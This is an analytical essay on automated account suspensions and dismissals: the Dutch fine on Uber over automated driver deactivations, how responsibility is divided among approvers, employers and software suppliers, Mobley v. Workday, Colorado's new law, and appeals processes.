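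CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports on a student paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which found that Microsoft's automatic blocking function could lock out every user of a test network, including its administrator. The paper is evidence of how large a lockout can become, but it can't confirm or refute the 1 percent error rate that Microsoft's figure implies. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but advised customers to leave the function on and adjust it for particular devices and users.

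Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that such functions matter most to organisations with too few security staff, but that they need careful tuning. These organisations also have too few people to tune the functions or to review a block outside working hours.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for suspensions the company called brief. The case is the best test so far of whether a reversible block is a serious decision.

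The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of a group of Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) puts the number of drivers at 171. According to CNIL, the complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them temporarily or permanently. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European base in Amsterdam. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over the information and €290 million in 2024 over the transfers, leaving the complaint about disconnections unresolved.

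Brahim Ben Ali, a driver from near Lille, also went to the French regulator. Uber disconnected him after he helped organise protests in 2019, and he told Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that he got no explanation. He called the disconnection "the equivalent of being fired". Ben Ali believed an algorithm had made the decision, but his account alone can't establish that.

*When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the Dutch authority's statement on Uber. From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or if the driver's ratings were low, and it deactivated the account permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that no human assessed these cases.

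Reuters, which saw the decision, reports that the behaviour Uber's systems treated as fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Either can have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who couldn't be found, which the driver could have given in a two-minute call.

The authority counted the temporary deactivations, as well as the permanent ones, as automated decisions under the GDPR. CNIL explains that this is because a driver with a blocked account can't make trips or earn anything. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, and noted that it has since stopped the violations.

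Uber rejects both the decision and the amount. In a statement in WPXI's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, it said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that drivers now have human reviews and a right of appeal. It gave Reuters more specific replies:

- Suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.
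- Uber did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review.
- It never automated permanent deactivations at all, whatever the authority says about low ratings.
- The fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, 126 people in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings.

The count of 126 people covers a single year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. According to PPC Land, the authority has not published a total. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per person, which makes Uber's complaint sound stronger than a full count would. The authority based the fine on the company's size, setting it at about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover, when the law allows up to 4 percent.

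The dispute over permanent deactivation is about facts, and the appeal may settle it. Uber's answer on the fraud suspensions is more relevant here because it is the standard argument for temporary suspension, that the block was short and a person decided anything permanent. The authority did not accept that this was enough. According to CNIL's summary, its reasoning rested on the lost income. The shortest suspensions, such as ten minutes on a quiet afternoon, might still have too little effect to matter in law.

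Uber has appealed, as Mills & Reeve noted in November in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Paganini thinks the appeal will have to establish whether the human reviews Uber points to existed between 2018 and 2022 or came later. Courts often reduce or annul large fines. PPC Land cites an analysis that found close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge, and Uber is still contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024. A court could reduce the fine without disputing that suspension significantly affects a driver.

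The drivers receive none of the fine. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, told Reuters it is preparing a class action for compensation.

Mills & Reeve, a British law firm, warns that even the UK's looser rules might not have permitted Uber's process. The EU's Platform Work Directive will require a human to make any decision to suspend a platform worker. California's SB 947 excludes identity tools, which leaves employers there fairly free to lock accounts automatically.

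### Did the fraud need an instant response?

Uber's case for suspending drivers before a review was weak because inflated fares do little harm per hour. Suppose half of the flags for detours are right, a dishonest driver overcharges passengers by $15 an hour, and a suspended driver loses $20 an hour. Leaving every flagged driver on the road costs passengers an average of $7.50 an hour per flag, while suspending them all costs innocent drivers an average of $10. At these dollar amounts, suspension does less harm than waiting only if more than 57 percent of flags are right (20 / 35).

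The platform can also take the milder step of holding back the disputed part of the fare until someone has looked at the route. The passenger gets a refund if the detour was unnecessary, and the driver keeps working either way.

When a passenger reports an assault, the platform should suspend the driver immediately, because another trip could put someone in danger. It should also have a person available to review the report the same night. Putting a suspected detour and a suspected assault under the same "fraud or safety" flag would make the detour seem more serious than it is.

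### Who loses money during a suspension

If software locks an office worker on full pay out of their account for two hours before a manager restores it, the worker loses very little, and the employer pays for two hours of work it didn't get. An Uber driver loses income from the first minute, because the drivers in the Dutch case are self-employed and paid per trip, as mind's *Netherlands* points out. A driver who would have made $180 on a Saturday loses all of it if suspended for the whole day, and still owes that day's payment on a leased car.

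The timing of the wait widens the difference. If the approver works office hours, most of the wait falls at night and at weekends. An office worker sleeps through much of that time, while for many drivers those are the busiest hours of the week.

An employee has a contract and the driver doesn't, but both lose income while they are suspended without pay. A warehouse employee who earns $25 an hour loses $600 if her employer suspends her without pay for three eight-hour shifts. If the review clears her, back pay repairs most of the damage, unless her rent fell due in the meantime.

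A nurse is a harder case because any harm from locking her out falls on patients, and keeping her on full pay does nothing for them. If software blocks her access to patient records at two in the morning because someone in another city has logged in as her, she can't check whether the patient in front of her is allergic to penicillin. A colleague has to leave another bed to look it up.

So pay is a good test only where nobody else depends on the worker's access. For clinical staff, the hospital could end the session in the other city and ask the nurse to confirm her identity with her badge at a ward terminal. She could still read her own patients' records, but exports would stay blocked. Exempting clinical accounts from automatic blocks would be simpler, but a stolen clinical login can open thousands of medical files. If the hospital lets software disable these accounts, every ward needs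 an emergency login that records who used it and why.

Full pay also leaves some losses uncovered. A salesperson may live largely on commission and a waiter on tips, so both would lose income if they received only basic pay. Paying average earnings over the previous 12 weeks would be fairer, and would work for drivers too. Money doesn't repair a reputation either. Ibrahim Diallo's colleagues had grown distant by the time he returned, and people tend to draw conclusions from a colleague's absence.

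Continued pay also moves the cost of delay to the party that can shorten it. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 200 drivers in a year for two days each. At $180 a day, the drivers lose $72,000 and the platform has no financial reason to hurry. If the platform has to pay that money, it has a financial reason to spend $33,000 a year on an on-call rota.

Platforms will object that paying suspended drivers means paying fraudsters not to work. The strength of this objection depends on how accurate the flags are. If 8 percent are right, about 92 percent of the money goes to people who did nothing wrong, and the platform can try to reclaim the rest once a person has confirmed the fraud. If 90 percent are right, most of the money goes to fraudsters, some of whom will never repay it. With flags that accurate, it may be reasonable to pay drivers only once they are cleared, provided the review takes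 hours rather than weeks.

### Keeping a suspension temporary

A suspension easily becomes permanent in practice because nobody has to do anything for it to continue. If an account stays off until a manager re-enables it, a manager on holiday can turn an hour's precaution into weeks without access. The software has then made the decision by default, just as it does with a veto window. Five rules prevent this:

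- **Automatic expiry:** every block starts with an end time, and access returns at that time unless someone has acted.
- **A review deadline:** the approver has to answer well before the block expires, so that a deputy can take over if necessary.
- **Continued pay:** the worker receives their average earnings until a person has decided the case.
- **Notice:** the worker promptly learns what the software blocked, why, until when, and whom to call.
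- **A named person for extensions:** the block lasts longer only if that person has read the file and signed for a new end time.

The expiry time has to match the hours when someone can review the case. If the approver works only on weekdays, a 24-hour suspension imposed on Friday evening would expire on Saturday before anyone had reviewed it. If someone is on call, four hours is plenty. An employer that wants short suspensions therefore has to pay reviewers to cover weekends, or accept that some people who pose a real threat will get their access back.

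Security staff may reasonably worry that ending a suspension will return the account to an intruder. If they suspect a stolen password, they can require a new password and a fresh identity check before the suspension ends, which should keep the intruder out while letting the worker back in. These steps wouldn't stop a worker who is suspected of theft, since that worker could complete both. In that case, the software could restore the account but block data exports until a set time, giving the approver a little longer to decide while the worker can still do some work.

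An expiry time does little if the software can impose the same block again. A four-hour suspension that is renewed six times a day lasts as long as the software keeps flagging the same login as suspicious. The software should therefore need new evidence before it suspends the same person again, and the employer should limit the total time suspended. After ten working days, for instance, the employer would have to either submit a final measure to an approver or restore everything.

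Extending a suspension should be approved with the same care as any other action, because a person is then deciding to keep the worker out. The acting service can check an extension the same way it checks a dismissal, with the new end time included in what the person signs. A suspension must also stay separate from the orders that follow a dismissal, so it shouldn't change the worker's status to "terminated" or email the guards.

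Notice of a suspension shouldn't go to the account the software has just locked. If theft is suspected, the notice can leave out details of the evidence, but it should still include when the suspension ends and whether the person will be paid. Security staff also need notice. In a 2025 incident described by CSO Online, Defender blocked a compromised account and restricted logins on several devices. Analysts mistook these restrictions for a spreading attack and raised an emergency with security leadership before they discovered the cause.

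An employer can test the expiry rule with a dummy worker too, by checking that a suspended account reopens when nobody has reviewed the case. Going by Microsoft's description, an account that automatic attack disruption has disabled might well stay locked unless the employer has added its own timer.

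## Who answers for a wrong approval

In the attendance case at the hypothetical warehouse, a deputy refused the dismissal because most of the worker's absences turned out to be protected leave. Suppose instead that the HR manager had signed the first version of the file and the letter had gone out. The worker would want somebody to be accountable for the mistake, which could mean four things:

- giving reasons: someone explains why she lost her job and what they looked at before agreeing
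- bearing blame: someone did wrong, and other people hold it against them
- paying compensation: someone makes up her lost wages
- putting the error right: someone reinstates her and corrects the record behind the mistake

No single person could do all four. The manager can give reasons, because he knows what he read and why he signed. The employer has the money and the power to reinstate her, but only the outside leave firm can refile her leave under the right staff number. Blame is harder to place, because the manager hurried, the firm misfiled the record, and whoever set up the system let it treat an unrecognised staff number as "no approved leave".

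Some people who work with AI already separate these meanings. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey about clinicians, one respondent wrote that "blame is less important than insight and then change", and also wanted compensation where it applies. Another would hold the hospital that bought the tool responsible. A dismissed worker might well care most about getting the job and the wages back.

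### The case for a named approver

The case for naming an approver is that anyone who approves a measure they could have refused answers for it. A particular person approved the dismissal and could have refused, so that person answers for it.

Naming the approver gives the worker somebody to question, and may also make the approver more careful. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, cites an earlier experiment in which people who knew they were responsible for the overall result made significantly better decisions than people who didn't.

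Answering for a wrong approval can mean owing the worker an explanation or being to blame. An approver who had the power to refuse owes the worker an explanation, but is to blame only if they could also have known that refusing was right. The claim that the approver could have refused is weak if they had no time to work out which cases to refuse.

### Moral crumple zones

In an influential 2019 paper on how people assign blame after accidents with automated systems, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the human operator's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human in Elish's cases takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

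*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) explains why blame tends to fall on the nearest operator. Observers can easily see that the operator failed to step in, but earlier causes are harder to trace. The operator is often also the easiest person to sue, which has led to a second term, "liability sink".

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which applies Elish's idea to military teams, describes two ways an operator can end up in this position. Some operators understand the situation but can't change it, and others lack the information to understand it. Its example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after which the military punished personnel but nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems those people worked in. An approver lacks control when they know a case is weak but also know that the director wants the whole list signed,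 and lacks information when the evidence file omits the leave record.

A register of approvers' names can make this worse, because it records how many errors each person let through but not the quality of the recommendations they received. Of the two hypothetical employers with equal refusal rates, one had accurate software and a careful approver who caught 90 percent of wrong recommendations, and the other had poor software and a careless approver who caught 5 percent. If the approvers swapped jobs, the careful one would miss 92 of 920 wrong recommendations and the careless one 38 of 40. The register would then list more than twice as many wrongful dismissals under the careful approver's name, and it would omit the person who bought the poor software.

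An approver who has a complete file, enough time to read it and real authority over the decision, but signs without reading, still deserves the blame for a wrong approval.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people mostly can't do what oversight policies expect of them. In his view, requiring oversight anyway gives false reassurance, so agencies can adopt faulty tools that they would otherwise have had to defend. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when a tool does harm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before anyone relies on that oversight.

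The same thing could easily happen with dismissals. Suppose a works council complains that a third of the attendance program's flags are based on wrong records. The company replies that a manager approves every dismissal, and uses this as a reason not to fix or replace the program.

Supporters of a named approver can reply that an employer can produce the evidence Green wants. It can plant test cases and count how many wrong recommendations its approvers catch. If they fail the test, the employer should not advertise their signatures as a safeguard. Green was also writing about public agencies, which owe the public a justification that a private warehouse does not, although a regulator or a works council could demand something similar.

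Removing the approver leaves the worker with nobody to question, as Ibrahim Diallo found. This is a persuasive reason to name somebody, but it doesn't show that the approver should be the only person named. Also naming the person who chose the software and the person who set the threshold would answer much of Green's objection, because a worker or a court could then ask them why they kept using a program that was wrong a third of the time.

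### How responsible people feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel responsible for a choice that software has narrowed for them. The 274 participants watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each video led to a critical situation, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last video every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked who was responsible.

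Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those who could choose from two, four or six. Two actions were enough to remove the difference, since those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one action did not hold the AI's developer more responsible than the others did, so they did not simply shift the responsibility to the developer.

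Participants in the single-action group could still have rejected that action, but across the whole experiment participants did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The researchers call this option a pseudo-choice because rejecting everything couldn't save the drone. Refusing a dismissal is a better option, since the worker keeps the job, but it becomes something like a pseudo-choice if a manager resubmits the case until another approver agrees.

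The participants had little experience with drones and nothing real was at stake, so the result may not apply to an HR manager with a week to decide. The group with one action also made the most accurate decisions, because the simulated AI never removed the right answer during the first nine videos. When software is that reliable, a real choice makes the overseer feel responsible but lowers accuracy somewhat, though the attendance program is far less reliable.

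### How responsible other people think they are

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults to judge a fictional legal decision that had gone wrong because somebody, or something, had given too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions and rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What the AI and the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
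|---|---|---|
| The AI organised documents and the reviewer decided | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| The AI recommended and the reviewer could change or reject its advice | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| The AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

A recommendation-only system is meant to work like the middle version in Liu and Li's study, while careless approval resembles the last. Participants were most lenient towards the reviewer who did least. That seems fair if the reviewer had no power to do more, but too generous if they had it and didn't use it. Liu and Li changed the AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene together, so we can't tell from their results which of these mattered. Their participants were also all between 18 and 35.

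Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Their four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, described a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as turning down qualified applicants from a protected group. The description didn't show which member had caused the mistake. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

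This held even when participants imagined themselves as the team member. In one experiment, they gave themselves about 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one. This result is surprising because people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, and that this explained the effect better than beliefs about whether an AI has a mind. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but the difference appeared in all four experiments.

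The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Liu and Li varied how much the AI did, while Nyilasy and colleagues varied whether the partner was an AI or a person. An approver may therefore get less blame as the software does more of the work, but still more than if a colleague had done it. An approver would probably be blamed more for signing a program's mistaken recommendation than for signing a team leader's.

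In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), when decision-makers followed advice, slightly more responsibility passed to a human adviser than to an AI adviser (37.5 against 35.0 for unselfish advice and 37.8 against 35.7 for selfish advice). When they rejected it, whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. The study therefore gives no sign that an approver who overrules software shares responsibility differently from one who overrules a colleague, although the approver's own boss may see it differently.

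### Blame that the software cannot carry

A court can't order a program to pay a worker's lost wages, so any fault that people assign to the software has to go to somebody else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who receives it in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* As mock jurors, 199 American participants judged stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of data. Each participant read two of the stories and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

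About 36 percent had given the AI some of the blame. If they had regarded the AI as the company's product, the company would have received that share. Instead, part of it went to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

That range is very wide, none of the stories involved a dismissal, and the participants decided alone, without the discussion a real jury has. Still, the direction is worrying for dismissals. The approver corresponds most closely to the user in the stories, and the worker is the victim, whom jurors might fault for failing to answer a message about missing leave.

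Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people held developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected the developers to pay more. Even people without legal training distinguish between who deserves blame and who should pay.

### Dividing responsibility between approver, employer and supplier

A sensible division follows control. Each party should answer for the things it could have changed:

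| | Approver | Employer | Software supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | What they read and why they agreed | Why it uses the software and who set the threshold | How the software reached its recommendation |
| Bearing blame | Carelessness despite enough time, evidence and authority | Thin files, impossible workloads, ignored complaints | Known defects and exaggerated accuracy claims |
| Paying compensation | Rarely | Normally | A share, if a defect contributed |
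| Putting the error right | Reports the mistake and supports reversal | Reinstates the worker and looks for similar cases | Fixes the defect and warns other customers |

The employer normally pays for a wrong approval because employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make in the course of their work. The employer also chose the approver, the software and the number of cases. Making the employer liable lets the worker claim against one party without first finding out whose fault the error was.

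The EU's AI Act already divides oversight duties between supplier and employer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that only the supplier has to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias also comes from motivation, organisation and other conditions that the employer controls. For example, a supplier can display a warning, but it can't reduce an approver's queue from 200 cases to 60.

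### Mobley v. Workday

The most informative American case on a supplier's liability concerns hiring, not dismissal. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. He says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs he applied for through the software, and that it discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

Responding to the lawsuit, a Workday spokesperson told ITPro for *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers keep full control. Here the supplier is making the familiar argument that the software only recommends.

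In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) continue. American discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains that an employer can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to a third party, and that the third party can be liable too. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the court relied on the allegation that Workday's software took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

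On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected most of another attempt by Workday to have the case dismissed, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Claims under California's employment discrimination law and the federal disability law can proceed. In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the firm's lawyers say this includes applicants from outside California, because the plaintiffs allege that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in the state. They also stress that the judge has not ruled on the merits. At this stage a court asks whether the alleged facts would be enough to support a claim if they were true, so nobody has yet established that the software discriminated.

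Dismissal, like hiring, is traditionally the employer's job, so a worker could try the same argument against a supplier whose software recommends dismissals. The argument would be weaker the more carefully the employer's own approver investigates, because the employer has then delegated less and the supplier is harder to call its agent. Careful human review may therefore leave the employer as the only party liable, even for an error that began in the supplier's code. An employer that wants the supplier to share the cost should write that into the purchase contract.

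The case also concerns only discrimination. If a worker loses a job because a scanner broke, and the error had nothing to do with race, age or disability, *Mobley* would not help that worker sue the supplier.

### Colorado's rule on fault

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaces the state's earlier AI Act. Under the new law, when an automated system materially influences a decision that breaks the state's discrimination law, a court divides the fault between the system's developer and its deployer, usually the employer, according to their relative responsibility.

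Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* adds that the developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to in a contract. If the developer sells a program for planning shifts and the employer uses it to choose whom to dismiss, the employer alone is liable. The law voids any contract clause that passes on a party's liability for its own discrimination.

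According to Holland & Knight (2026), the law does not create joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the parties at fault. Suppose a discriminatory dismissal costs a worker $100,000, a court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the employer and 40 percent to the supplier, and the supplier is bankrupt. If each party owes only its share, the worker collects $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the employer owes the whole $100,000 and has to pursue the supplier itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability as a narrow exception for companies and users who handle generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims lose less when blame is misplaced. This seems right for dismissals, since the employer, not the worker, chose the supplier.

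The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* leaves out much of access removal. DLA Piper (2026) lists cybersecurity and fraud-prevention technology among the law's exclusions, which would probably cover many lockouts and the fraud flags that close drivers' accounts. Ogletree Deakins notes that the law covers employees and job applicants, but the bill describes the covered work as an opportunity that creates or may create "an employer-employee relationship", which offers little to contractors.

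The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, but this depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A legal challenge by xAI could also delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026).

### The record that makes each party answerable

A court can divide fault only if it can find out who did what. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe what they call decision–action lineage, an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation, the decision and the action to its effects. Each stage has a minimum set of entries, and each handover between software agents gets an entry of its own. For a dismissal or an access removal, the record needs at least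 these:

| Entry | What it helps to establish | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation, with the software version | What the program proposed, and whether other customers had the same fault | Supplier |
| The version of the evidence file, and which parts the approver opened | What the approver knew or could have known | Approver, or the employer if the file was incomplete |
| Time spent, and the number of cases waiting | Whether the approver had time to read the file | Employer for the workload, approver for haste |
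| The approver's reasons, in their own words | Why they agreed | Approver |
| Refusals and returns, including earlier ones in the same case | Whether someone kept resubmitting the case | Whoever resubmitted it |
| Who chose the software and set the threshold, when, and what error rate they knew of | Why the case arose at all | The named executive |

Employers are most likely to leave out the last entry, the threshold and its date, but it can change who appears responsible. Suppose an approver has 40 hours a month for attendance cases and receives 60 of them, which allows 40 minutes for each. An executive then lowers the threshold, and the caseload rises to 200, which leaves 12 minutes for each. If the record contains only the approver's name and the 12 minutes, a reader will think the approver was careless. If it also includes the threshold and its date, the reader can see that the executive's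 change reduced the time available.

Colorado's law will require part of this record. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, companies must give a person an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and the person can ask for the system's name, version, developer and data sources. Companies must also keep records for three years. These requirements cover the software well, but the worker would not learn from them how long the approver spent on the decision or who set the threshold.

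The worker doesn't necessarily need the approver's name. Dismissed workers are rarely angry enough to turn up at someone's house, but approvers will think about the risk, and some will refuse the role. The employer can give the worker the reasons and a contact with authority over the case, and disclose the name to a court, a regulator or a worker's representative. SB 947's notice to dismissed workers is similar, since the contact person need not be the reviewer.

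### When the record is used against approvers

A log of what an approver opened, for how long and with what result can also be used to monitor the approver. The company already owns software that scores people on such data, so it could easily rank approvers by cases per hour and send a warning to the slowest, who would include the careful ones.

Employers are even more tempted to set a target for refusal rates. In the attendance example, 35 percent of the investigated flags were based on a wrong record. If the employer expects approvers to refuse no more than 5 percent of recommendations, an approver who receives 100 such flags can refuse at most five without missing the target. At least 30 of the 35 people flagged on a wrong record would then lose their jobs.

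Approvers will also adapt to whatever the log measures. If an approver leaves a file open during a 45-minute lunch, the log records 45 minutes of review. Review time is therefore useful mainly for identifying approvals that were too fast, since nobody reads a 20-page file in 15 seconds. A long review time is little evidence that the approver read the file.

A few limits would keep most of the benefit. The employer can seal the details of each case until a worker complains or an auditor selects it in a random sample. Managers can see totals for the whole group of approvers rather than a ranking of individuals. Approvers can see their own records and add notes, such as "leave system was down all morning". Approvers who do poorly on planted test cases should get help before they face discipline.

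A worker who has lost a job has a strong claim to know whether anyone read the file, but this conflicts with the approver's claim not to have every click timed. The worker's claim should take priority once someone disputes a particular case. Most cases are not disputed, and for those nobody needs to look at the timing data.

### Appeals after the fact

An employer could also let the software act without prior approval and rely on appeals to correct its mistakes. This is cheaper, because a person reviews only the cases that workers contest. Appeals also bring in better evidence, because the affected worker has the most reason to search for a missing leave email. Colorado's new law relies on this method. According to Bill Sponsor's summary, it gives people the right to correct wrong data and, after an adverse decision, to request meaningful human review and reconsideration.

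The drawback is that an appeal helps only those who lodge one, and only after they have lost the work. In a hypothetical platform that flags 1,000 drivers, 300 of them wrongly, suppose that half of the wrongly flagged drivers appeal and that reviewers uphold 80 percent of those appeals. If reviewers at an approval gate would catch 70 percent of the wrong flags, the results are:

| Arrangement | Wrongly deactivated | Later reinstated | Still wrongly out |
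|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal only | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Prior approval only | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Prior approval, then appeal | 90 | 36 | 54 |

Combining the two leaves the fewest people out. Someone other than the approver has to decide the appeal, because the approver would be judging their own work. The table may slightly overstate the benefit of the combination, since the errors the approver missed are probably harder to spot, and the second reviewer may miss them too. The table also omits drivers who deserved deactivation but kept their accounts because an approver wrongly refused.

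Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for *The Gig Trap* (2025). Forty had lost access to an account at some point, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those 40 of wrongdoing. A platform has little reason to clear someone it still believes guilty, so this is good evidence that wrongful deactivations happen and that some workers get their accounts back.

The survey is much weaker evidence of how often they happen. Even with a random sample, a percentage based on 40 people would be uncertain by about 15 points either way. This was not a random sample of drivers, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer a human rights organisation. The survey also can't show how many of the others were innocent but never got a hearing.

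The reversal rate in a platform's own appeals depends on which drivers appeal and how the platform decides their cases, so it can differ widely from the share of flags that were wrong. Suppose that 70 of the 700 rightly flagged drivers in the example also appeal and that seven of them succeed. The platform then reverses 127 of 220 appeals, or 58 percent, although only 30 percent of its flags were wrong. If it rejected nearly every appeal without reading it, the reversal rate would be close to zero, but 30 percent of the flags would still be wrong.

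Seattle may eventually produce better figures. Its deactivation ordinance for app-based workers, in force since January 2025, generally requires 14 days' notice, a human review, and a way for the worker to challenge the decision. Under the ordinance as passed, the city's labour office can enforce only these procedures until June 2027, when it can also start judging whether deactivations were justified. Until then, reversals will mostly reflect the companies' reviews of their own decisions. To estimate how often the software is wrong, the city would also need to check a random sample of deactivations that nobody appealed.
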